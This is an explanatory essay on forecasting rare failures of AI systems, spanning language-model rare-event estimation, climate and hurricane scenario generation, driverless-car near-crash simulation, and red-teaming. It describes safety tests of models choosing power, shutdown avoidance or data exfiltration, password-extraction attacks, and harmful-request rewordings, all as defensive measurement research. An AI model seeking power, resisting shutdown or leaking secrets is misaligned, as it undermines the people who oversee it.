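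Incident reports also omit the unfamiliar situations that a system handles well. If one company's cars fail in 10 of 20 such situations and another's fail in 10 of 100,000, an incident database will contain 10 entries for each. The public knows about the 7,000 dark traffic signals that Waymo's cars crossed only because the company wanted to defend its record.

A log of unfamiliar situations, including those that ended safely, would be more useful than incident reports for estimating how often systems fail in them. It could start with requests for remote help, which a car sends when its software has low confidence, whether or not anything then goes wrong. But a log of these requests would omit cases in which the software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty. The Cruise car started to pull over before any remote worker had connected to it, and the Uber car did not alert its operator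 until a fifth of a second before the impact.

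## Forecasting rare language-model failures from small tests

Incident reports describe past failures, but developers would like to know before releasing a language model how often it will fail. Safety tests are tiny compared with real use. According to Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a test might cover thousands of examples, while a released model may process billions of queries a day. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

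In one test, a version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed one kind of misconduct in none of 2,800 runs (mentioned in Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026, *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*). By the 3/*n* rule, that result is compatible with any rate up to about 1 in 930. Since 2025, researchers have developed several ways to estimate the rate itself from a test of practical size.

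### Measuring risk when nothing goes wrong

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal a thousand times and then a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a prompt produces a given bad output its *elicitation probability*. This measure can distinguish between prompts that get the same result on a single test. Two prompts can both pass even though one is a million times more likely to fail next time.

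Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show that checking one answer per request can miss rare harmful answers. They gave 313 harmful requests to five models trained to refuse them. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable next word. When the researchers drew 10,000 random answers to each request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

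Sampling thousands of answers per prompt takes a lot of computation, so Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and multiplying the probabilities of the words in the sentence gives the probability of the whole sentence without any sampling. This method can measure probabilities far too small to observe by sampling, but it leaves out every other way of wording the same harmful answer.

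### From the ten worst prompts to a forecast

The method first converts each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln *p*)

A higher probability gives a higher score. For example, a probability of one in a million has a score of −2.63, and a probability of 50% has a score of 0.37.

The next step uses *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, such as the highest flood in a century. Its central theorem concerns how the maximum of a sample behaves as the sample grows. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a stable distribution at all, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the family called Gumbel. They then treat the top end of the scores as a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

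ln *S*(ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

*S*(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, and *a* is negative because higher scores are rarer. In a test of *m* prompts, the highest score gets a share of 1/*m*, the second highest 2/*m*, and so on. The researchers fit the line to only the ten highest scores because the theory is about the tail, and typical prompts provide little information about it.

Among *n* uses, the riskiest prompt should be roughly a one-in-*n* prompt. Setting *S* to 1/*n* and solving for the score gives the forecast:

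*Q*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*)/*a*

The corresponding probability is exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 prompts. The riskiest has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing the bad output, the tenth riskiest has a one-in-100-million chance, and the eight between them fall on the line through those two. The fit gives *a* = −3.32 and *b* = −14.28.

| Rarity of the prompt | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
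|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Test | Test | Forecast | Forecast |
| Score | −2.91 | −2.22 | −1.53 | −0.83 |
| Chance of the bad output | 0.000001% | 0.01% | 1% | 10% |

The chances are 10<sup>−8</sup>, 10<sup>−4</sup>, 10<sup>−2</sup> and 10<sup>−1</sup>, so the exponent halves each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the developer ran each test prompt once, the chance of seeing a bad output would be about 1 in 8,600. The test would almost certainly show no bad outputs, even though the forecast failure rate for the worst of 100,000 prompts is one in ten.

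The forecast depends heavily on the slope. If the tenth riskiest prompt had a one-in-a-million chance instead, and the riskiest stayed the same, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would drop from 10% to 1.7%. With only ten scores, a different random selection of test prompts could easily change the slope by that much.

Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one bad output occurs when every prompt runs once:

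1 − (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)…(1 − *p<sub>n</sub>*)

A model can be likely to fail at least once across many prompts even when it is unlikely to fail on any one of them. If each of 100,000 prompts independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on Anthropic's Claude models. Some tests measured whether a model would give out dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological topics. Others used multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase the model's power, protect it from shutdown or move its data elsewhere. For each chemical and biological topic, another model wrote 100,000 prompts, and the researchers used 100, 500 or 1,000 of them to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

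On dangerous information, the forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. This difference matters because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release an unsafe model. Anthropic reports a success rate of 86% in its summary, but only for forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000.

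The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Some of those errors would have no practical effect, since many of the probabilities were so small that the output would never occur either way.

On the multiple-choice questions, forecasts for the worst prompt were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Developers most need a forecast when no test prompt has made the bad option more likely than not. In those cases the gap was narrower, with errors of 14 and 18 points.

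In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key term. They correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst prompt's chance of success would exceed 50%. They also used forecasts to choose which of two models should write test prompts on a fixed budget. They chose the better model in 63% of settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that was better more often. When the outcomes differed more than a hundredfold, they chose correctly 79% of the time.

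These experiments extrapolate by a factor of about a thousand at most, but going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses would require a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the same line to continue that far, but they could not check this because generating enough prompts would cost too much. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas prompts in deployment change as users find new uses for a model and attackers learn what works.

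### A failure mode missing from the test

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast is usually too high, which is the safer direction to err, even if the tail really is straight. Chance scatter in the ten scores tends to flatten the fitted line, and a flatter line reaches any given rarity at a higher score. For a hundredfold extrapolation, the average forecast would be correct for a deployment 4.6 times as large. This fits the finding that only 34% of the original forecasts were too low.

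A straight line will also predict too much risk when scores follow a bell curve. Such scores belong to the Gumbel family, but the logarithm of their tail probability bends downwards.

The error can switch to the dangerous side when the prompts include a rare group that behaves differently from the rest. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 is in an unusual dialect, and the model gives a bad answer to such prompts half the time. A test of 1,000 prompts contains none of them with a probability of 0.9999<sup>1,000</sup>, or about 90%. In 100,000 uses there will be about ten of them, and the chance of having none is only about 1 in 22,000. In general, if the group makes up a share ε of prompts, the chance that a test of *m* prompts misses it and a deployment of *n* prompts meets it is approximately:

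*e*<sup>−*m*ε</sup>(1 − *e*<sup>−*n*ε</sup>)

When the test misses the dialect, all ten highest scores come from ordinary prompts, so the forecast is the same as if the dialect did not exist. In the earlier example, the developer would forecast a 10% chance for the worst prompt when the true chance is 50%. If the ordinary prompts had been safer and the line had given a forecast of one in a million, that forecast would have been 500,000 times too low. Over 100,000 uses, the chance of at least one bad answer to a dialect prompt is about 99.3%.

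Fitting the line to more scores or using a more flexible curve would not help, because the ordinary prompts carry no information about the dialect. A larger test would help, but the developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including even one in the dialect. One such prompt is enough to change the line, but not to show how risk varies within the group. A test with ten of them on average would need 100,000 prompts, as many as the deployment itself. The developer could detect that the test lacks some kinds of prompt by estimating the missing mass, but could not learn from that estimate how the model would respond to them.

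Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the extrapolation on prompts from WildChat, a collection of about a million real ChatGPT conversations. They used several scores, including the length of the assistant's reply and a toxicity rating. The forecasts were too high for some scores and too low for at least one, and the size of the error varied widely. A developer therefore can't measure the error on one kind of risk and apply the same correction to another.

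### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model further to make the forecast more accurate. They repeatedly split a pool of prompts into a small test set and a larger deployment set. They fit the line to the test set, compare its predictions with the highest scores in the deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the squared difference. An early version of the method often made the model more predictable by making it less safe, so they blocked any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk.

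The first experiment used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The model's instructions contained a one-word password that it was never to reveal. Each test set had 44 prompts and each deployment set had 891. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimised by computer to extract the password, so a test set usually contained none.

The training reduced the squared error of the forecast for the worst prompt, measured on the logarithm of the probability, about sixtyfold. Ordinary training against leaks made the model about equally safe, but it reduced that error less than twentyfold and changed the model's behaviour on everyday prompts over a hundred times as much.

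The second experiment used a simulated agent that had to reach a goal on an 8-by-8 grid while avoiding traps. Training for predictability reduced the forecast error about fourteenfold, but ordinary training reduced it fifteenfold. Training for predictability was clearly better only after a further statistical correction to both forecasts. When the researchers repeated the password experiment on a model with 8 billion parameters, the improvement was only about 1.4-fold over three runs, partly because the larger model's forecasts were better to begin with.

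The results show that training can make a known kind of rare failure easier to forecast, but not that it does so for an unknown kind. The passwords in the final tests were new to the model, but the training pool had included the same types of attack. A developer who has enough examples of a rare attack to train on can add them directly to the test.

### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

The forecasts above concern differences between prompts. Most of the 2026 research is about how often a model gives a certain kind of answer to one fixed prompt. This research complements the forecasts, because Jones and colleagues need an elicitation probability for each prompt and had no efficient way to measure it for answers with many possible wordings.

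Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, draw answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration. If *p*(*x*) is the probability of answer *x* under the real model and *q*(*x*) its probability under the copy, each harmful answer counts as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) instead of 1. The sum of these values, divided by the number of answers drawn, estimates how often the real model gives a harmful answer.

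Suppose one harmful answer has a probability of one in 100,000 under the real model and one in five under the copy. Its weight is the first probability divided by the second, or 0.00005. About 100 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful, and 100 × 0.00005/500 gives the true probability of one in 100,000. With 500 answers from the real model, the developer would probably see no harmful answer. In Angell and colleagues' tests, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match direct sampling.

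They then used it to study how wording affects the chance of a harmful answer. Another model rewrote each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Llama-3.1-8B's chance of a harmful answer rose from about one in eight million to 28% under the riskiest rewording. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be badly wrong for the same request worded differently.

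Angell and colleagues also used estimates on 30% of the reworded requests to forecast the worst prompt in a group, and the forecasts agreed well with the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test because they split the reworded requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts.

Importance sampling works only if the altered copy makes the same kinds of mistakes as the real model. Reichherzer and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, which they had trained to write more secure code. In one task, the copy's failures included none of the insecure programs found by direct sampling, and importance sampling gave an estimate about 77 times too low. This gap is like the missed dialect, except that it is among the answers instead of the prompts. A user can detect it only by drawing the large direct sample that the method is supposed to replace.

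A method called ALE estimates rare failure rates by extrapolating a trend instead of reweighting samples. It reverses the change that safety training made to the model's word probabilities, and continues past the model before safety training until failures are common. It then measures the failure rate there and how quickly the rate changes, and extrapolates back to the safety-trained model on a logarithmic scale. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling, for rates as low as about one in 100,000. Each batch required checking only about 1,000 answers.

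ALE's estimate was 1.3 times the true rate in the task where importance sampling failed badly. ALE's weakness is that it assumes the trend stays straight all the way back. One of its other estimates was about eight times too low, and another was five times too high. Importance sampling was more accurate on short pieces of code, where each failure could take only one form. All the tests used one model and short coding tasks.

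Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, used a similar extrapolation on harmful requests to a model with 4 billion parameters. They blended the model with a less safe version of itself, measured how often various blends complied, and followed the trend back to the original model. The method needed up to 30 times fewer answers than direct sampling. However, that figure is for identifying which prompts would fail at least once in 100,000 tries, which a method can do correctly while still getting the prompts' failure rates wrong.

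Liu and colleagues sample from the unaltered model. Their method, *weighted ensemble sampling*, pauses the model at several points while it writes many answers. At each pause, the method copies unfinished answers that seem to be heading towards the bad outcome and drops some of the others. The copies share the original answer's weight, so an answer that stood for 1% of the total might become ten copies that stand for 0.1% each. The estimate is correct on average even if the method guesses badly which answers are heading towards the bad outcome.

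Individual estimates can still be far off. In a test on a small story-writing model, the true rate of toxic stories was about 1.2 in 100,000. The best versions of the method averaged very close to this rate over 40 runs, but the variation between runs was larger than the estimate, and these versions were only about twice as efficient as direct sampling. On larger models, the method beat importance sampling in three categories of harmful request. In two of these, however, the model complied 2–4% of the time, and at such rates direct sampling with the same budget would have worked about as well.

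Even with these methods, researchers still need to give an upper limit on the failure rate when they see no failures. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) used importance sampling on arithmetic problems that models now almost always solve. Where a model made no errors on a type of problem, the paper reports only that the error rate is below about five in a million.

Comparing the methods also requires a suitable way to score their estimates. If the true probability is one in 100,000 and a method estimates one in a billion, the estimate is too low by a factor of 10,000, but its squared error is only about 10<sup>−10</sup>. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules designed for such small probabilities.

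### Why the behaviour needs a name

Each of these methods requires someone to define failure in advance. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) makes this the first step of its procedure, which adapts techniques physicists use to study rare events in molecules. The researchers chose a harmless behaviour, asking how often a model trained on children's stories would write something very hard to read. A standard readability formula scored every story, and the sampling method used those scores to search for extreme cases, so it could not have worked without a formula or some other judge.

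Another language model usually judges whether an answer is harmful, and it makes mistakes. Angell and colleagues warn that a capable enough model might also misbehave in ways that the judge fails to detect. The sampling would then give a precise estimate of how often the judge detects failures, not how often they occur. Better sampling also can't reveal a behaviour that no test measures, such as the flattery in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o.

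Liu and colleagues studied what happens when testers broaden the definition of a failure after sampling. They first counted only very toxic stories as failures, then lowered the threshold, which raised the true failure rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. When they reused the old samples, importance sampling and a related method gave estimates about 60% too low, because those methods' samples were concentrated on the original kind of failure. Weighted ensemble sampling gave estimates within 15% of the true rate, and within about 2% in its better versions.

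This is a good reason to store answers from the unaltered model, so that testers can check them for behaviours defined later. But the new definition in this experiment was a milder form of the old one. An unrelated behaviour might be so rare in the stored answers that the estimate would be zero, and someone would still have to think of looking for it.

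## Generating scenarios that the record does not contain

Testers can look only for failures that someone has thought of. One remedy is scenario generation, which means producing plausible cases that the record lacks. Some scenarios come from a simulator, which calculates what would follow from a given starting point. Others are stories written by people or language models.

A simulator's only information about the world is the laws and data its builders put into it, but it can still produce surprises because nobody can work out by hand everything those laws imply. A physics-based model of the atmosphere can produce an unrecorded storm that is as credible as the model's equations. A simulator trained on recordings may instead inherit their gaps. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) describes simulators trained on videos of ordinary driving, in which nearly every dangerous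 moment ends safely. The researchers gave two of them the view from a car up to two seconds before each of 100 real crashes, and the simulators often continued the scene without a crash.

### Thousands of winters from one climate model

In January 2014, south-east England had 30% more rain than in any January for over a century, and the Thames valley flooded. In *High risk of unprecedented UK rainfall in the current climate*, Thompson, Dunstone and colleagues (2017) asked whether anyone could have known that so much rain was possible. They combined 35 years of observations, or 210 winter months from October to March, with simulations that the Met Office, Britain's weather service, had run to test its climate predictions. For each year, the Met Office had run a physics-based model 40 times from the conditions observed in May and 40 times from those observed in November. Because weather is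 chaotic, the runs soon diverged into different winters, each of which could have happened.

Pooling the runs gave 22,400 simulated winter months, over 100 times as many as the record. Thompson and colleagues called the method UNSEEN, for "UNprecedented Simulated Extremes using ENsembles". The method is useful only if the simulated weather resembles real weather, so they cut the simulations into thousands of artificial records, each as long as the real one. They compared the rainfall in these with the real record by its average, spread, asymmetry and weight of tails. On all four measures, the real record fell within the range that covered 95% of the artificial ones.

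The simulations gave a 7% chance each winter that at least one month would set a new rainfall record in south-east England. At that rate, the chance of a new record within ten years is about 52%. The chance of a record in at least one of four English regions was 34% per winter. The larger sample also narrowed the uncertainty. With only 35 simulated years at a time, the analysts could not rule out a 1% yearly chance of a month with at least 234 mm of rain, but with all the simulations, they put the chance at 0.05%.

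Running the model more times reduces the error due to chance but doesn't correct errors in the model itself. If the model produces too little rain in its heaviest storms, it will do so throughout the 22,400 simulated months. The four checks might miss this error because the 35 years of records contain few extreme months for comparison. Thompson and colleagues accept that results from a single model may be overconfident. They also did the analysis after the flood, so it shows that the method could have given a warning, which is weaker evidence than a warning issued in advance. Fathom, a company that models floods, reports in *Using UNSEEN approach to attribute regional UK winter rainfall extremes* that researchers later applied the method to five extreme rainfalls from 2015 to 2021, but these had also already happened.

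*Capturing Unseen Spatial Heat Extremes Through Dependence-Aware Generative Modeling* (2025) tests a scenario generator by using a 1,000-year climate simulation in place of the short real record. The researchers train the generator on 36 years of the simulation, then compare the heat extremes it produces with those in 660 withheld years. This can test whether a generator extrapolates correctly from a short record, but only for the simulated climate.

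### Steering an ordinary hurricane

Waiting for rare storms to turn up in random simulations takes a lot of computing. Lin, Chien and colleagues (2026), in *Extremes on Rewind*, mention one collection that holds 7,424 forecasts from each of 92 starting days and fills about two petabytes. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, instead search for an extreme storm directly, starting from a real hurricane and looking for small changes to the surrounding weather that would have made it a disaster.

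Their main example is Hurricane Fiona, which moved north to Canada in 2022. They wanted it to turn west and hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. Leaving out a term that suppresses abrupt changes in the first hour, the search minimises:

*J* = (*h* − *g*)² + α*D*

Here *h* is the forecast height at which the air reaches a certain pressure near where Sandy came ashore, and *g* is a very low target for that height, corresponding to a very intense storm. *D* measures how much the starting conditions have changed, and α sets the penalty for changing them. The researchers used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network. Its design lets a computer calculate how each small change in the starting conditions would affect *J*. The search adjusts those conditions to lower *J*, runs the forecast again, and repeats this 1,000 times.

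After the search, the simulated Fiona turned west and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa in two days, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for the real Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes to a trough of low pressure in the jet stream, which then merged with the hurricane. The same method turned four other hurricanes into storms stronger than Sandy. But the intensity depends on α, a parameter the user chooses. Multiplying α by five gave a storm of about 940 hPa, and multiplying it by ten gave one of about 950 hPa.

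Hakim and Agrawal checked the result in several ways. Versions of the model with finer grids produced a storm in nearly the same place, though slightly weaker, at 929 hPa on the finest grid. Weather-balloon records from Virginia suggested that the trough was barely plausible. Its temperature about 5.5 km up fell to −22°C, while the lowest on record for that date at one station was −21°C. Hakim and Agrawal also ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes of a similar size to the starting conditions, and none came close to the altered storm. By the 3/*n* rule, the chance that random changes of that kind would produce such a storm is at most about 0.3%. This bound does not estimate how often such a storm would occur, and Hakim and Agrawal state that their method gives no probability.

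The greatest weakness is that the model's grid is too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. In the unaltered forecast, Fiona's pressure was mostly 985–990 hPa when the real storm's was 930–935 hPa. A search for extremes is also likely to find any error in the model that makes extremes too easy to reach. A better test would be to run the altered starting conditions through a detailed physics-based model, as the researchers recommend.

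Lin and colleagues worked backwards from real disasters. They used an AI model that generates 66 hours of weather at once, and fixed the last moment to match the disaster. This gave them 1,000 possible histories for each of three events. For the 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest, the actual temperature rose quickly, but all 1,000 generated histories began too warm, by up to 5.8°C, and then stayed roughly level. Lin and colleagues warn that some of their histories may be physically unrealistic, even though they end in an event that happened.

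### Hurricane Harvey from one hour of rain

Tsao and colleagues also tested their rainfall model, StormGen, on Hurricane Harvey, one of the storms withheld from its training. They gave it one hour of rainfall data from about the time Harvey reached Texas in August 2017, and it generated 64 ways the storm might continue.

For two river basins north of central Houston, the median continuation brought 268 mm of rain in 24 hours, and one in ten brought more than about 460 mm. The reference figure of 168 mm lay within the generated range, but the median was about 60% above it. The reference comes from a weather model that uses radar and other observations, so this was not a direct comparison with rain gauges.

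The generated storms fit the general pattern of Harvey's rain, which fell in repeated bursts. That makes them useful for testing drains and reservoirs, because flooding depends on the timing of rain as well as the total. When Tsao and colleagues scaled 39 historical rain patterns to the same 429 mm, the peak river flows in their flood model differed more than twofold. But the 64 generated versions all represent one storm, so they can't be counted as 64 more years of data when estimating how often floods occur. StormGen also tends to make storms too long and too wet, and Tsao and colleagues say its output needs correction before anyone uses it for such estimates.

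### Invented near-crashes for driverless cars

Driverless-car companies simulate rare events because waiting for them on the road would be slow and dangerous. Waymo (2026) has a simulator that can produce camera and laser data for a tornado or an encounter with an elephant. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive 3D scenes. In The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google DeepMind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*, Waymo attributes these abilities to Genie's training on a huge and varied set of videos. An elephant in the road may therefore have precedents in the videos even if Waymo's cars have never encountered one, just as a record local storm may have precedents elsewhere.

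Realistic images don't show that a car drives better after training on them. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) tested whether training on generated near-crashes improves planners, the neural networks that choose a car's path. They rebuilt recordings of ordinary street scenes in 3D, moved another vehicle onto a collision course, and calculated how the car could brake or swerve to avoid it. They then trained two planners on 100 of these near-crashes, mixed with ordinary driving, and tested each planner 2,000 times in a separate simulator.

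After training on near-crashes, the collision rate of one planner, SparseDrive, fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. The other planner, UniAD, improved only from 66.7% to 65.2%, and its head-on and side collisions became slightly more common. The researchers had also given SparseDrive extra manoeuvres to choose from, but these alone raised its collision rate to 57.0%, so the training accounts for the improvement.

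SparseDrive's gain may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers kept the version from whichever stage of training gave the best simulated driving results. SparseDrive also matched human drivers less closely on recordings of ordinary driving. Its planned position three seconds ahead was on average 1.62 metres from the human driver's, up from 0.95 metres. The new paths are not necessarily worse, but a developer would want to know why they changed.

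Tailoring the invented scenes to a planner's weaknesses seems to help. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that tailored scenes lowered the collision rate from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another planner, DiffusionDrive. Scenes made by fixed rules lowered the rates only to 17.9% and 34.3%. SparseDrive's initial rate was much lower here than in the study by Theocharous and colleagues, so the two studies' final rates are not comparable.

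All these collision rates come from simulated driving, which is weaker evidence than fewer crashes on real roads. The scenes also show dangers that their designers already had in mind. In *M4World* (2026), synthetic clips of a truck hauling trees made a vision system better at detecting that unusual vehicle, but the researchers first had to describe it in text and pictures. A method like this can supply examples of a case missing from the data only after someone has identified that case.

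### Writing a path from hazard to harm

Many possible AI harms depend on how people and institutions react. There are no reliable laws for simulating those reactions, so people write scenarios instead. John Organek, who plans for long power cuts, told the National Academies workshop that his organisation divides risk into threat, vulnerability and consequences, each of which involves probability.

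A useful story about AI has to connect the same elements. Suppose a mental-health app misclassifies a patient's flat voice as calm. The clinic uses the app's scores to decide whom to call first, and nobody reviews the patients with low scores. The patient is in crisis but waits three weeks for a call. Writing out the steps shows where someone could intervene. For example, a nurse might phone a few low-scoring patients each day, which would also catch errors unrelated to voice.

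Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) automated scenario writing in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*. They collected 38 ideas for health products and used the language model GPT-4o to write use cases for each, specifying the users, the patient, the setting, the intended benefit, a possible harm and how the failure could unfold. A language model then simulated the people involved and the responses of their surroundings. Finally, a model condensed the result into a five-sentence story.

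The researchers then asked people to suggest harms that such products might cause. Among those who had read no stories, 79.1% of the answers concerned two of the 17 types of harm in the classification, privacy and well-being. Those who had read stories spread their answers much more evenly over all 17 types.

This is evidence that stories increase variety, but variety is only a partial measure of foresight. If most real harms involved privacy, the people who had concentrated on privacy would have made the better forecast. Sorting answers into 17 existing types also can't show whether anyone thought of a harm outside those types.

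The overlap between two independent lists could help estimate how many harms both missed. Suppose one group lists 40 harms and another lists 50, with 20 on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's harms, so if every harm is equally easy to think of, its 50 harms are about half of a total of 100. The two groups together found 70, which leaves about 30 that both missed. But some harms come to mind much more easily than others, and these tend to appear on both lists, so the estimate will usually be too low. This problem would probably be worse if the lists came from two language models trained on similar text.

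The most direct test would be to store the lists before a product's release and compare them with the harms that follow. Isolated successes are weak evidence, because people remember the scenarios that came true. Alice Hill of the Council on Foreign Relations told the National Academies workshop about a 1998 scenario by the oil company Shell, in which a huge storm on the US Atlantic coast set off youth activism, new rules on fossil fuels and lawsuits over climate damage. Hill said that parts of it had since happened. Judging Shell's foresight would require knowing how many of its other scenarios did not come true.

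### Asking insurers to price an imagined disaster

*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes that the US government run a yearly exercise on AI catastrophes, based on the attack scenarios that the Treasury sends to terrorism insurers. Those insurers estimate their total losses and how much they, other insurers and the government would each pay. Most insurers have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants, estimated losses exceeded $240 billion. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4–7 million a year to run.

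The proposal would add a professional loss estimate, which most written scenarios lack. It could also reveal that many insurers depend on the same cloud provider or AI model, which none of them could see from its own accounts. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might be global and set off further disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb in one city. They reply that even an AI-caused disaster would often do familiar damage, such as that of a cyberattack or a biological weapon. That is a good answer for those cases, but it doesn't help with new kinds of harm.

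They also point out that terrorism insurance seemed impossible in late 2001 and is now a thriving industry. The scenario exercise can explain only a little of this change, because the government began sharing insurers' losses under a law passed in 2002 and the yearly exercise started only in 2016.

Carpenter and colleagues argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible disasters. But an insurer needs a probability to set a price, and the terrorism exercise doesn't give that probability. A $240 billion loss has an expected cost of $240 million a year if its yearly chance is one in 1,000, but $2.4 million if the chance is one in 100,000. CSIS proposes a federal database of AI incidents to supply the missing data on how often losses occur and how large they are, though this would help least with novel harms.

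### When detail makes a story more convincing

The main objection to detailed scenarios is that each added detail can make a story feel more likely while making it less probable. If a story has five steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance of the whole story is 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 33%. The probability that *A* and *B* both happen can't be higher than the probability of *A* alone, but people often judge the combination to be more likely, which psychologists call the *conjunction effect*.

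People can judge a scenario more likely when it contains more detail, although added detail can never raise its probability. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in an experiment at a 1982 forecasting conference, reported in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983). Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The second group's average was more than three times as high, apparently because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

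The experiment shows that the two groups' estimates were inconsistent, but not which was further from the truth. The group given the detailed version may have estimated too high because the story was persuasive. Or the other group may have underestimated the chance of a suspension because no cause came to mind, as people underestimated the causes missing from the car fault tree, in which case the story corrected an error. A forecaster who has both estimates should at least make them consistent by raising the estimate for a suspension alone or lowering the one for the detailed version.

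The wording of the question also matters. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of people gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for men who had had a heart attack at all. When the researchers asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made this mistake. Counting cases seems to make it easier to see that one group contains the other.

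The stories about healthcare AI might have a similar effect on readers. GPT-4o wrote stories using both the role-playing method and a simpler one, then judged them. The role-playing stories won about 69% of comparisons on "likelihood of harm or benefit", a criterion Zhao and colleagues used to measure how realistic a story seemed. A high score is a reason to expect readers to take a story seriously, but it is not evidence that the story's events are probable.

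Defenders of scenarios reply that their purpose is preparation. Hill argued that scenarios can stimulate and discipline the imagination when the future may not resemble the past. For example, a hospital can imagine a week without its cloud provider to find out whether its staff could still look up prescriptions, whatever the chance of such an outage. But preparation doesn't follow automatically. According to Hill, a 2006 report in the *Harvard Business Review* set out the risks of a pandemic and recommended scenario planning, but businesses and policymakers did not use it to prepare for COVID-19.

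The reply only partly answers the objection, because money spent preparing for one disaster isn't available for another. Planners can reduce the problem by using the detailed story to estimate the damage and a broader event to estimate the probability. For the hospital, the broader event is any week-long loss of the cloud provider, whether caused by a hijacked plane, malware or a faulty update. That event is at least as probable as any single story about it, and the same paper backups would help in every case. Choosing between backups and a very different precaution still requires probabilities, which for novel harms usually have to come from expert judgement.

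## Red-teaming as a search for unknown failures

In red-teaming, testers use a system and try to make it fail, instead of imagining what it might do. The practice began with military war games in which one group played the enemy. Security specialists later adopted it for computer networks, and AI companies now use it on language models. Testers can find failures that no scenario writer thought of, but how often they do depends heavily on what the organisers ask them to look for.

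### How an exercise runs

The organisers first choose the testers, who may be the developer's own staff, outside specialists, members of the public or other AI models. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends a mixture, because technical staff are best at investigating a model's weaknesses while specialists can better judge what a failure would do in their field. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes several drawbacks of relying on a company's own staff, who may know too much about the product, may be too alike and tend to use the developer's own categories of harm.

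The testers then get instructions and access to the model for half an hour to two weeks. They submit the conversations they think show a failure, and a judge, either a person or another model, decides which ones count. A winner of the 2024 contest at the DEF CON hacker conference recalls, in an article for the research centre CSET, that one tier accepted only substantial flaws backed by hundreds of samples. Entries also had to be in English, because the judges had trouble grading Japanese and Korean. This rule probably made the judging more reliable, but it excluded any failure that happened only in Korean.

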